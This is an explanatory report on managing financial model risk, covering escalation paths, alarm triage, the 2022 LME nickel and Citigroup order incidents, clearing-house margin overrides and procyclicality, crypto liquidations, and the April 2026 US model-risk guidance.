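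A bank can collect this evidence by running the fallback alongside the model every day, including in calm markets, and scoring both against the losses that follow. For the trading desk, this takes almost no extra work because the fallback is a single number. After a few turbulent periods, the bank would have some idea of how inaccurate the model must become before switching to the fallback is worthwhile.

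## When should a person be called in, and does it help?

A bank should let the system make the first, cautious response to an alarm. The bank should call in a person to find the cause and approve anything that increases risk. In a market shock, people are too few and too slow to act first. In two British cases from 2022, staff also switched off or clicked past safety controls. People are most useful when they know something the data don't yet show, such as a policy announcement due tomorrow. Research suggests that large manual adjustments to sales forecasts help more often than small ones, but that is only indirect evidence about markets.

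### Who receives an alarm and what they may decide

When an alarm moves the trading desk to a fallback rule, somebody has to find out whether the market has changed, the price feed has failed or the alarm is false. An escalation path names that person in advance. It also sets out what they may decide alone, how long they have, and what happens if they don't answer. For the desk, it might look like this:

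| Who receives the alarm | What they may decide alone | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analyst on duty | Switch to a second price feed; move the desk to a stricter fallback step | 15 minutes | The system phones the head of market risk |
| Head of market risk | Move the desk back one step; approve an emergency model with an expiry date | 30 minutes | The system phones the chief risk officer |
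| Chief risk officer | Let the desk exceed its fallback limit, for example to spread a sale over several days | 60 minutes | The stricter limit stays in force |

The bank can derive these deadlines from the loss it is willing to risk while it waits. Suppose the system does nothing by itself, and the desk still holds $100 million of shares after volatility has doubled to 2%. If price moves are spread evenly over a 390-minute trading day, the loss that the desk has a 1% chance of exceeding after t minutes is:

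$4.65 million × √(t / 390)

This loss is $0.9 million after 15 minutes and reaches the desk's cap of $2.5 million after about 112 minutes. The three deadlines add up to 105 minutes, which leaves about 7 minutes to sell anything. If the system has already cut the holding to $54 million, the loss stays within the cap for a whole day, so people have a day to investigate instead of less than two hours.

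The analyst may tighten the desk's limit alone but needs a senior manager to loosen it, because cutting the holding to $54 million by mistake costs about $92,000 in trading, while wrongly restoring it could cost millions. Traders who want to keep their positions are also more likely to pressure a junior analyst than the head of risk. On an options desk, however, the analyst should be able to stop only new option sales, because hedging has to continue.

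### When alarms outnumber people

Suppose a bank monitors 400 models, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every day. (The desk's CUSUM test exceeds that rate at a threshold of 3 if returns have fat tails.) The bank can expect four false alarms on a quiet day. Reviewing them at 45 minutes each takes three hours, or 15 minutes for each of 12 reviewers.

That workload is light, but reviewers learn from it to dismiss alarms without reading them. If one model a month really starts to fail, they see one true alarm among about 84 false ones, so dismissing every alarm would be right about 99% of the time.

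Suppose a shock sets off alarms on 60% of the models. The reviewers then have 240 cases, which take 180 hours in total, or 15 hours per reviewer. To finish within one trading day of six and a half hours, the bank would need 28 reviewers, and to finish within two hours it would need 90. On a quiet day, those 90 people would have two minutes of work each. Hiring can't solve this, so the system has to apply the fallback rules without waiting for a review.

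The order in which reviewers take cases also matters. If ten of the 240 models control most of the bank's risk and reviewers take cases in random order, they will finish the last of those ten after about 14 hours on average. If the system puts those ten first, the reviewers will finish them in 45 minutes.

Citigroup's UK trading business lost $2.7 million in 2018 partly because its monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, describes the incident in its *Final Notice* (2024). A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large, but the monitoring system didn't show that they belonged together. Staff saw the alert for the purchase, split the order and sent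 part of it, but they didn't see the alert for the sale until the closing auction was over. The one-sided purchase pushed up the closing price, and the firm took the loss when the price fell back the next morning.

Grouping alarms by cause saves even more time than ranking them. If the 240 alarms have eight causes, eight reviewers could each investigate one cause for 90 minutes. All 12 reviewers could then check three models from each group in another 90 minutes. The work would take three hours instead of 15.

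A group of alarms may hide an unrelated fault. If 12 of the 240 alarms come from a broken data feed and are scattered at random among the groups, the 24 checks have a 27% chance of missing all of them. Because a feed can break in the same hour as a market crash, the system should group alarms by the data and market factors that the models share, as well as by time.

### Nickel on the London Metal Exchange

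On 8 March 2022, two junior employees in Hong Kong switched off the London Metal Exchange's only automatic protection against extreme nickel prices while their managers in London were asleep. The UK markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, later fined the exchange £9.2 million.

The protection consisted of price bands. One limited the gap between consecutive trades, and a wider one limited how far the price could move from a reference level. Before that week, the wider band had never blocked a trade in any metal. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), the exchange had designed the bands to slow sudden price moves of any kind, but its staff used them to catch typing errors and faulty algorithms. When the bands blocked orders that traders had placed on purpose, staff saw the bands as the problem and widened or suspended them.

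On Monday 7 March, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose from about $30,000 a tonne to $50,300. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) explains that firms that had bet on a fall faced large margin calls and had to buy nickel to close their positions, which pushed the price up further. The exchange's senior managers discussed a price limit and a suspension of trading but decided against both, partly because they expected the price to fall.

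Nobody told the night staff about these discussions. From 1am to 7.30am London time, the exchange relied on a team in Hong Kong, usually of two people. They had senior managers' phone numbers but little guidance on when to call. The evening handover email said that London had suspended the price bands several times that day and that Hong Kong might face the same situation.

| London time, 8 March | Nickel price | What happened |
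|---|---|---|
| 1.22am | $50,225 | Hong Kong sends an email to mailboxes that nobody monitors at night |
| 2.54am | $53,980 | Hong Kong sends a second email |
| 4.49am | $60,000 | Hong Kong suspends the price bands |
| 5.44am | $70,000 | The price is still rising |
| 6.08am | $101,365 | The price peaks as managers begin to discuss a suspension |
| 7.30am | about $80,000 | Managers meet and decide to suspend trading |

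The Hong Kong team suspended the bands because traders were complaining about rejected orders. It emailed managers about this at 5.04am but never considered phoning. The team didn't think controlling the price was its job. "It's decided by the market, decided by the traders, not... us," one member told the FCA. A board member happened to wake at about 5.30am and saw the price on his phone. The exchange suspended trading at 8.15am.

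By then the clearing house's system had calculated margin calls of $19.7 billion, nearly four times Monday morning's record of $5.1 billion. Managers feared that several member firms would default. The exchange cancelled all of that day's nickel trades, worth $13.4 billion, and kept the market closed until 16 March. Two trading firms, Elliott and Jane Street, challenged the cancellation, but the High Court ruled it lawful, according to Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*.

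A rule to phone a manager whenever the price rose 10% above the previous close would have prompted a call by 2.54am, almost two hours before the team suspended the bands. But a call might not have stopped trading, since the same managers had watched the price rise by two-thirds on Monday without halting the market. Keeping the bands would have had a more certain effect. The wider band limited moves to $6,000 an hour, so the price could have risen by about $7,900 in the 79 minutes from the suspension to the peak, rather than by more than $41,000 as it did.

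The price bands could not have removed the largest cause of the volatility, which the FCA found was a set of large positions outside the exchange that the exchange couldn't see. In a statement carried by Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*, the London Metal Exchange accepted only that the price had risen more quickly than it otherwise would have. In Shanghai, by contrast, an automatic circuit breaker had already suspended nickel trading that night after a 15% rise, without anyone having to be called in.

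The exchange had given its staff the wrong combination of powers. Two junior employees could remove a safeguard without approval, but only senior managers could stop the market. The exchange also kept no reliable record of its band settings. Senior managers didn't learn that the bands had been suspended until about 9 March, and the FCA didn't learn until 19 May.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

Two months later, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order worth $444 billion. The trader had typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700.

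The trader did check the order. One field should have shown the order's total value, but the price feed was down and the system used a price of −1, so the field showed minus 58 million. This was close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could not override 65 of them, but could dismiss the other 646 without reading them, and did. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list and would have been little help anyway, because it showed only that the system couldn't calculate the value without market data.

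The automatic blocks worked better. They stopped $255 billion of the order, according to the FCA. The rest went to a trading algorithm, whose own controls suspended another $163 billion. An absolute limit on the total value of an order would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit for about nine years, but the London desk had none.

The people who monitored the algorithm were less effective. The usual team was on leave for a UK public holiday, and an employee from another desk was covering. That employee received 284 alerts about oversized orders and didn't pass them on. Colleagues on the covering desk saw European share prices falling and searched the news for a cause, without realising that their own firm was responsible. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the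 trader had cancelled the order. When nobody answered, it waited four hours before following up.

The trader found the mistake by accident while checking a junior colleague's work. The risk system should have shown a position of about +$1.1 billion, but it showed -$800 million and falling. The trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The PRA and the FCA fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

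The trader's second check revealed the error because it compared the firm's position with a figure the trader had worked out separately, while the first compared the order with a number the trader had just typed. A firm could build a similar check into its system by asking the trader for the expected dollar value before showing the calculated one, and blocking the order if the two differ by more than, say, 10%. The system should also reject any order whose value it can't calculate.

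One of the algorithm's controls had also become outdated. Until March 2020, it suspended trading in a share after a 5% price move. Staff then raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident in 2022. An adjustment made for a crisis needs an expiry date so that it doesn't become the normal setting. In another part of the firm, derivatives traders changed a limit on order size 985 times in about 14 months without the required approval.

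### Overriding a clearing house's margin model

Clearing houses sometimes replace the margin their model calculates with an amount that people choose. Global standard setters want them to define in advance when they may do this, who decides and how they review the decision. The main evidence comes from *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), a joint report by the Basel Committee (BCBS), a committee of central banks (CPMI) and the international association of securities regulators (IOSCO).

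Of the clearing houses surveyed, 42% had overridden their margin model at some point since 2020. About 68% had a process for deciding when to do so, but few of those had a specific trigger. Usually, staff notice a problem, such as backtests showing too little margin, and pass the decision to the chief risk officer, a risk committee or the board. Only 32% of the clearing houses with a process said they shared it publicly.

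An override can raise or lower margin. Suppose a clearing house guarantees the desk's $100 million position and assumes closing it out would take two days. At 1% volatility, the 99% margin is $3.29 million. If staff expect a dangerous weekend, they might assume four days instead, which raises the margin to $4.65 million before any price has moved.

Now suppose volatility doubles, and the model raises the margin to $6.58 million overnight. Staff might spread the increase over three days to give members time to find the cash. On the first day the margin would be $4.39 million, and the chance that a two-day loss exceeded it would be 6% instead of 1%. This second override reduces the clearing house's own protection, so it needs a stronger justification and a firm end date.

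Clearing houses did both in March 2020 and in the commodity turmoil of 2022. Their stated reasons included ensuring enough cover, limiting the size and speed of margin increases, and preparing for risks that market prices did not yet reflect. The London Metal Exchange's clearing house made a related decision during the nickel crisis. On 8 March 2022, it calculated margin from the previous day's closing prices instead of that morning's much higher ones. This avoided margin calls that several members probably couldn't have paid, but the clearing house would have been short of collateral if the higher prices had been genuine and lasting.

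BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO call this discretion "valuable and necessary". The survey measured how often clearing houses used it, but not whether it made margins more accurate. Clearing houses and regulators don't always review overrides afterwards, so much of the evidence on whether they help has never been collected. Members also find overrides hard to plan for. Only 46% of the intermediaries surveyed said they could estimate margin calls before receiving them, and a tool that reproduces the model can't predict a decision to override it.

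The January 2025 report therefore proposes that each clearing house should:

- define the situations in which it may override the model, the people who may do so and the largest adjustment they may make without a formal model change
- monitor the result that the model would have given, and review each override afterwards
- consult members on the procedure and on the results of those reviews
- tell regulators the size and duration of overrides, and explain the reasons to the members affected.

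In May 2026, CPMI-IOSCO (2026) proposed adding this to their guidance for clearing houses and asked for comments by the end of June. Regulation Tomorrow's *CPMI-IOSCO consult on updated guidance and public disclosures to implement initial margin* (2026) summarises the draft, which keeps the main elements of the earlier proposal. CPMI-IOSCO describe the additions as an acceptable way to meet existing principles, not as new standards, so a clearing house could choose a different approach.

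Most of the industry's objections concern other parts of the package. FIA (2026), a trade association for the futures industry, strongly supports the rules on overrides but wants clearing houses to publish the total size and duration of their overrides, whereas the January 2025 report would have them give those figures only to regulators. ISDA finds the changes too general and wants regulators to require clearing houses to take the 2025 report into account.

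In *CPMI-IOSCO Consultation on Updated Guidance and Public Disclosures to Implement Initial Margin* (2026), CCP Global, the clearing houses' association (formerly CCP12), doesn't oppose the rules on overrides but criticises the draft for leaving out the banks and brokers through which most clients reach a clearing house. Those firms can also demand more margin than the model calculates, and clients told the standard setters that the firms often did so at short notice and without a clear explanation. The criticism is fair, since a client needs the cash whether the clearing house or the broker made the decision.

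FIA's proposal would make the evidence much better. If clearing houses published both the model's margin and the margin they actually charged, outsiders could compare each with the losses that followed. But staff might avoid a justified override because it could look bad later. Publishing totals after a delay, as FIA suggests for the regular disclosures, would reduce that pressure.

### Do people's adjustments improve forecasts?

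*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies where staff could adjust forecasts made by software. In three of the four companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Staff were also too optimistic. Their upward adjustments were much less likely to help than their downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

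A likely reason is that staff make large adjustments when they know something definite, such as a planned promotion, and small ones when they only have a feeling. Large adjustments made with good information are also more likely to help because an adjustment improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the model's error. If the desk's model puts volatility at 1% and the true figure is 2%, any override between 1% and 3% is an improvement, but if the true figure is 1%, every override makes the estimate worse.

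Optimism would be dangerous on a trading desk because an optimistic trader would adjust VaR downwards. Sales planners and traders have different incentives, so the size of their bias may differ. But the finding supports requiring more senior approval for an override that lowers VaR than for one that raises it.

The best case for human judgement is an event that isn't reflected in the model's data. Suppose a government will announce its trade policy tomorrow, and the head of market risk thinks there is a 50% chance that volatility will double. The desk's model still estimates daily volatility at 1%. If the desk keeps its $100 million of shares, it has a 5.6% chance of losing more than $2.5 million tomorrow. If the head of risk cuts the holding to $54 million tonight, the chance falls to 0.5%. No test on past returns could prompt that cut tonight, because volatility hasn't changed yet.

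With the costs used earlier for retraining, acting is worthwhile when the chance of a real change exceeds 20%, so a head of risk whose warnings come true one time in four would be worth listening to. Establishing such a record takes a long time, however. If three of the first ten warnings come true, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%. The bank should record the reason for every override and what the model would have done. It should also record the overrides that managers considered and rejected, so that it can assess their decisions not to intervene.

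People can also do worse because they have a machine to rely on, an effect psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, participants who had it were more likely to miss the event than those who didn't. They also followed the aid's wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. A risk analyst who checks a model only after an alarm could likewise miss a problem that the detector fails to flag, because the analyst may take the lack of an alarm as proof that the model is sound.

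The opposite mistake is to abandon a good model after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. This could happen with VaR, since even a correct model has occasional exceptions. A manager who overrides such a model after each exception would mostly be reacting to chance.

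Adding a person to a good model can reduce accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments covered many kinds of task, so the average is weak evidence about any particular trading desk.

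For the desk, whether the model or a person does better depends on the task. The model is better at estimating volatility from 500 days of returns, and a person who adjusts that estimate on a hunch will probably make it worse. But people are better at noticing that a price feed has repeated the same quote for ten minutes, or at knowing that a central bank will announce a decision tomorrow. An alarm should therefore come with a specific question for the analyst, such as whether a second feed shows the same prices or whether there is news that the model lacks. An analyst who is asked only whether to accept the model's output can easily click "yes" without checking.

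## Can safeguards at each firm make the whole market less stable?

Safeguards at each firm can make the market less stable if the same shock forces many firms to sell at once. Higher margin protects a clearing house against a member's default, and a lower trading limit protects a bank against further losses, but the resulting sales push prices down for everyone else. Clearing houses can reduce this effect by requiring more margin in calm markets, which makes hedging and trading more expensive all year. Their disclosures since 2020 clearly show that volatility raises margin calls, but the evidence that those calls cause more volatility is more indirect.

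### One round of the loop

Suppose a clearing house wants margin that covers 99% of losses over a five-day close-out. At a daily volatility of 1%, it needs 2.33 × 1% × √5, or about 5% of the position's value. If volatility doubles to 2%, it needs about 10%.

A fund with $6 million of capital holds $100 million of futures. It posts $5 million as margin and keeps $1 million in cash. Then volatility doubles, the price falls 1%, and the clearing house raises its margin rate to 10%:

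| Event | Fund's capital | Position | Margin required | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock (5% margin) | $6.0m | $100m | $5.0m | None |
| Price falls 1%, margin rate rises to 10% | $5.0m | $99m | $9.9m | $49m |
| Sales by similar funds push the price down 2% | $4.0m | $49m | $4.9m | $9m |
| The next sales push the price down another 0.4% | $3.9m | $39.9m | $4.0m | $1.3m |

(The table ignores losses on the futures that the fund is in the middle of selling.)

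The higher margin rate causes the entire $49 million sale. At the old rate, the fund would have needed $4.95 million after the price fell, so the $5 million it had would have been enough.

In this example the loop fades because each round of sales is less than a fifth the size of the one before. But if the $49 million sale and others like it had pushed the price down by 10% instead of 2%, the loss on the remaining $50 million would have used up all the fund's capital. The extra price falls also feed back into the margin model. A total fall of 3.4% in a day would raise a fast volatility estimate from 2% to 2.1% and the margin rate to 10.5%, forcing the fund to sell about $2 million more.

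A fund that had started with $11 million of capital could have paid the margin call without selling anything. Spare collateral therefore matters as much as the margin model. According to CCP Global's *PQD Quarterly Trends Report* (2026), 63 clearing houses required $1,692 billion of initial margin at the end of June 2026 and held $2,121 billion. The excess is about a quarter of the requirement, but the total doesn't show who owns it. The funds most likely to be forced to sell probably have the least spare collateral.

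### When firms share a trigger

A bank's own limits can start the same loop without any margin call. Suppose ten banks each have a trading desk with $100 million of shares and use the fallback ladder described earlier. They see the same market returns, so their alarms go off on the same day, and each sells $46 million of shares. Each bank had estimated that selling would cost 0.1%, or $46,000. If the combined $460 million of sales raises the cost to 1%, each pays $460,000. A bank that tests its fallback rule in isolation will miss this increase in cost.

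A shared trigger also makes false alarms more damaging, because the market faces one large sale instead of ten small ones spread over several years.

Different thresholds would help somewhat. With CUSUM thresholds between 3 and 9.15, the banks' alarms would come an average of 6 to 13 days after volatility doubles, depending on the threshold, so the sales would be spread over about a week. However, the early sales would enlarge the price moves that the slower banks measure and so trigger their alarms sooner. The funds that hit their loss limits in August 2007 forced one another to sell in much the same way.

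Clearing houses have shared triggers too. Some add a surcharge when an account's losses have exceeded its margin three times in a year, because a third breach takes its coverage below 99%. Kumanduri and Karimi (2026), in *Factor Model Analysis of Margin Backtesting for CCPs*, point out that a market shock can cause the third breach, so the clearing house adds the surcharge just as its margin model is also raising margin requirements. Both work at the Options Clearing Corporation, which applies such a surcharge.

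The earlier breaches may have nothing to do with the shock. Kumanduri and Karimi found that, for the 50 largest companies in the S&P 500, over 90% of breaches came in the five days around an earnings announcement. Suppose an account had shortfalls of $8 million and $5 million after two such announcements, and then a $20 million shortfall in a market crash. Under a common formula, the surcharge equals the third-largest shortfall of the past year, so the member owes another $5 million during the crash. Kumanduri and Karimi suggest collecting extra margin from exposed accounts before known events such as earnings announcements. This would spread out the margin calls, but it can't help with an unexpected shock.

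### Measuring how sharply margin rises

A rule is procyclical if it requires more money when markets are already under stress. Some procyclicality is unavoidable, because a margin model that ignored volatility would not protect the clearing house. The aim is to avoid margin increases that are larger or more sudden than the change in risk requires.

BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO propose that clearing houses publish a "large call" measure for their main contracts. If mₛ is the margin on one day and mₜ the margin on a later day, the measure is:

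large call = maximum of (mₜ − mₛ) / mₛ, for all pairs of days at most n days apart

Clearing houses would report it for n = 1 and n = 20, over the past three months and the past year. They would also report the largest rise in volatility around the same date, with volatility measured as the standard deviation of the past three months' daily returns.

Twenty days after the trading desk's volatility doubles, margin based on an exponentially weighted average with a decay factor of 0.94 has typically risen by 77%, while margin based on a 500-day historical simulation has risen by 8%. The three-month volatility measure has risen by only 40%, because two-thirds of its data still come from the calm market. A model that responded perfectly would double the margin, which would look like an overreaction compared with that 40%. The measure is therefore better for comparing clearing houses than for judging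 whether one of them raised margin too much.

Almost all of the 28 clearing houses that BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO surveyed already had some measure or criterion of their own, but their time horizons varied widely. In an earlier survey, about 40% had set an internal limit on how much margin should rise over a given number of days. When limiting margin increases conflicts with coverage, most clearing houses put coverage first.

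### The EU's three damping tools

EU rules dating from 2013 require each clearing house to use at least one of three tools:

- add a buffer of at least 25% to the margin, which the clearing house can use up when the calculated margin rises sharply
- give stressed observations a weight of at least 25% in the calculation
- never charge less than the margin based on ten years of volatility.

The table applies each tool to a $100 million position with a two-day close-out. The assumed volatility is 3% in the stressed period and 1.4% over the past ten years.

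| Tool | Margin at 1% volatility | Margin at 2% volatility | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.29m | $6.58m | 100% |
| 25% buffer | $4.11m | $6.58m | 60% |
| 25% weight on stressed data | $4.93m | $7.40m | 50% |
| Ten-year floor | $4.61m | $6.58m | 43% |

The floor looks best here because the market starts out unusually calm. If volatility were already 1.4% when it doubled, the floor would make no difference and margin would double. The buffer works from any starting volatility, but after the clearing house has used it up, a second shock has its full effect. Rebuilding the buffer too early would raise margin while members are still short of cash. With the stressed weight, the clearing house doesn't have to decide when to release anything, but the result depends on which stressed period it chooses.

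All three tools also limit how much members can borrow in calm markets. If the leveraged fund faced a buffered rate of 6.25% and still kept $1 million in cash, it could hold only $80 million of futures. After the shock it would have to sell $27 million instead of $49 million, largely because it started with a smaller position.

That protection is expensive. If every clearing house raised its margin by 25%, members would need about $420 billion more collateral, based on CCP Global's margin total. Some firms would hedge less or trade where no clearing house demands margin. Damping is therefore most attractive in markets where volatility tends to jump and members have little spare cash.

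A clearing house could instead keep margin low and let it rise slowly, but then it would bear more of the risk itself. If the $3.29 million margin stays in place after volatility doubles, the chance that a two-day loss exceeds it rises from 1% to 12%, and the average shortfall in those cases rises from about $0.5 million to $1.4 million. The clearing house loses money only if the member also defaults, but defaults are most likely in volatile markets. Losses beyond the defaulter's own resources can fall on the other members.

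### March 2020 and the tariffs of April 2025

According to BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, clearing houses raised the initial margin they required by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and mid-March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Margin more than quadrupled for cash equities and rose 62% for exchange-traded derivatives, but only about 20% for interest-rate swaps and currencies. Around 90% of the total increase came from the main margin models, and the rest from add-ons for risks such as large or hard-to-sell positions.

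BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO attribute the increase partly to volatility and partly to heavier trading. They also found that models with more conservative margins in calm times responded less to volatility, which supports the reasoning behind the damping tools. But these figures cover only the first half of the loop, from volatility to margin, and don't show how many positions members closed because they couldn't pay.

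In the days after the US tariff announcement of 2 April 2025, the problem was instead that margins were too low. Initial margin breaches at clearing houses reached a record worldwide that quarter, according to Risk.net's *Global CCPs suffer record IM breaches in tariff-hit Q2*, and the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation missed its coverage target at three of its services.

The table covers two services run by the US clearing group DTCC. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) clears US share trades, and MBSD clears mortgage bonds. The figures come from DTCC's *CPMI IOSCO Public Quantitative Disclosures Q1 2025* (2025), *CPMI IOSCO Public Quantitative Disclosures Q2 2025* (2025) and, for the quarter in which the Iran war began, *Public Quantitative Disclosures for Central Counterparties* (2026). Coverage is the share of daily checks on members' accounts in which margin was sufficient.

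| Quarter | Shares: lowest monthly coverage | Shares: median shortfall | Shares: largest shortfall | Mortgage bonds: lowest monthly coverage | Mortgage bonds: largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 99.81% | $0.7m | $9.3m | 99.76% | $1.3m |
| Q2 2025 (tariffs) | 99.55% | $6.9m | $342.6m | 98.74% | $320.8m |
| Q1 2026 (Iran war) | 99.80% | $0.7m | $308.7m | 99.31% | $24.0m |

In April 2025, coverage for mortgage bonds fell below the 99% standard. Coverage for shares stayed well above it, but the largest shortfall was 37 times the previous quarter's. It came on 3 April, the day after the announcement. A $1 million shortfall and a $300 million shortfall lower the coverage rate equally, so a clearing house can meet its target while a single account is badly under-margined.

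The largest shortfall for shares in early 2026 was almost as big, but DTCC traces it to an erroneous transaction that it later corrected. A surcharge or retraining rule that responded automatically to the size of a shortfall would have reacted to that error as it would to a market crash.

### The Iran war: record calls, few extra breaches

Margin calls rose sharply again in the first quarter of 2026. NSCC's largest daily call for variation margin, which covers price moves that have already happened, was $11.8 billion, against a daily average of $0.9 billion. Earlier peaks were $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2020 and $9.2 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to Risk.net's *NSCC logs record $9.2bn daily VM call in Q1*. The growth is partly due to US share prices, which have more than doubled since March 2020.

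NSCC's largest total call for initial margin was $16.5 billion, slightly more than the total it required at the end of March. Members had to find less than $16.5 billion in cash, because they could use any excess collateral they had already posted. The two peaks can't be added together, because NSCC includes variation margin in the fund it reports as initial margin. DTCC reports that no member failed to meet its payment obligations that quarter.

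According to Risk.net's *Commodity CCPs buck trend with IM breaches in Q1*, most clearing houses avoided a jump in initial margin breaches, and the exceptions were mainly in energy and precious metals. They included the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation, ICE Clear Europe and European Commodity Clearing.

Many clearing houses faced smaller market moves in the first quarter of 2026 than after the April 2025 tariffs, so their improved results don't prove that they had fixed their models. The S&P 500 lost more than 10% in two days in April 2025, but only about 4.6% over the whole first quarter of 2026. The war hit commodities hardest, and breaches rose there. Models whose data included April 2025 would also have started with higher margins, so part of the improvement could disappear as those days drop out of the data.

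The amount of margin is an equally uncertain guide to how models behaved. Clarus' *Record Q1 2026 CCP IM disclosures* reports that ten clearing houses held $697 billion of initial margin for exchange-traded derivatives on 31 March, 36% more than a year earlier. Some of that growth probably came from larger positions. For interest-rate swaps, margin rose 9% while outstanding contracts at the four largest clearing houses rose 25%, so margin fell relative to the size of the positions.

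Global averages don't settle the question either. CCP Global reports average coverage of 99.85% in each of the first two quarters of 2026. If 62 clearing houses had 99.9% coverage and one had 97%, the simple average would still be 99.85%.

### The dispute over VaR-based margin

Many clearing houses are moving from older methods that start from a set margin rate for each contract to models that calculate VaR or expected shortfall for a member's whole portfolio. Under the older methods, staff typically change the rates in steps, as CME did when it raised its gold margin by a fifth at once. A VaR-based model can make a smaller change every day. It also recognises hedges more fully, which Kumanduri and Karimi say lets members use their capital more efficiently.

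Clearing banks are less enthusiastic. The new models reduce sudden jumps in margin, but *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models* (Clancy, 2026) reports banks' complaints that they are less predictable and tend to set margin too low. Both sides have a point. A member can easily multiply a published rate by the number of contracts it holds, but it needs the clearing house's model and data to forecast a portfolio VaR. Smoother increases don't help a treasurer much if the treasurer can't predict how large they will be.

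Such a model can set margin too low for hedged positions. Suppose a member owns $100 million of one oil contract and has sold $100 million of another, each with a daily volatility of 1%. If their correlation is 0.95, the combined position has a daily volatility of 0.32% of $100 million, and a two-day margin of $1.04 million is enough. If the correlation falls to 0.80, the risk doubles even though neither contract has become more volatile. A model that still uses the old correlation will set the margin at half of what is needed.

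Kumanduri and Karimi cite research that supports Pritsker's concern about how filtered historical simulation handles changing correlations. Their example is Nasdaq Clearing, where a concentrated spread position in energy futures led to a large default in September 2018. The older methods also gave discounts for hedges, so they could have the same problem. A minimum margin for heavily hedged portfolios would limit the damage, but it would also make genuine hedges more expensive.

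### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges usually close a customer's position automatically once the collateral falls below a minimum, instead of giving the customer time to find more, as clearing houses do. This protects the exchange from unpaid losses, but each closure adds another sell order to a falling market.

Suppose the exchange requires collateral of at least 1% of a position's value. It will close a $100,000 position backed by $5,000 after the price falls about 4%, and one backed by $10,000 after a fall of about 9%. If closing the more leveraged positions deepens the fall from 4% to 9%, the exchange will close the less leveraged position as well.

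On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices plunged. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions forcibly closed within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. That figure is the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. Bitcoin regained part of its losses within hours, which suggests that forced sales had pushed the price lower than the news alone would have. But the news and the closures came too close together to separate their effects precisely.

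A faulty reference price made the damage worse. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about $0.65 on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar on some other platforms. Binance valued customers' collateral at the price on its own market, so it closed positions that would have had enough collateral at the prices on those platforms. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. A check against a second price source would have prevented some of these closures without delaying the justified ones.

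Some exchanges also closed profitable positions. When an exchange can't sell a bankrupt customer's position and its insurance fund can't absorb the loss, it may close the position against that of a customer who is profiting from the opposite bet. This keeps the exchange solvent but can break up a hedge. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of one coin and has bet $1 million on a fall in another. If both coins fall, the exchange may close the profitable bet and leave the trader holding the first coin. To limit the risk, the trader then has to sell that coin too, which adds another sell order to a market with too few buyers.

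## What do supervisors require?

Supervisors expect a bank to monitor its models, decide how much error it will accept and act when a model exceeds that limit. They leave almost all the numbers to the bank. The United States loosened its guidance in April 2026, while Canada and Singapore have issued new expectations that take effect in 2027. The US guidance doesn't cover AI agents, so banks that use them have to rely on other rules, such as those on orders and capital.

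### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance, SR 26-2, as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion of assets. The old guidance had a threshold of $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

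Under SR 26-2, a bank should monitor whether each model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. How often it checks depends on the model and on how much the bank relies on it. A model that no longer performs as expected may need an overlay, an adjustment or a redesign. Validation, the check that a model works and suits its purpose, normally comes before first use. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

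The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies set no numerical triggers and state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A supervisor therefore couldn't criticise a bank merely for having no drift test on its trading desk, but could step in if the bank took dangerous positions as a result.

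### What changed from 2011

The Federal Reserve's 2011 text was guidance too, but it was longer and more specific:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year for every model | Timing depends on the model |
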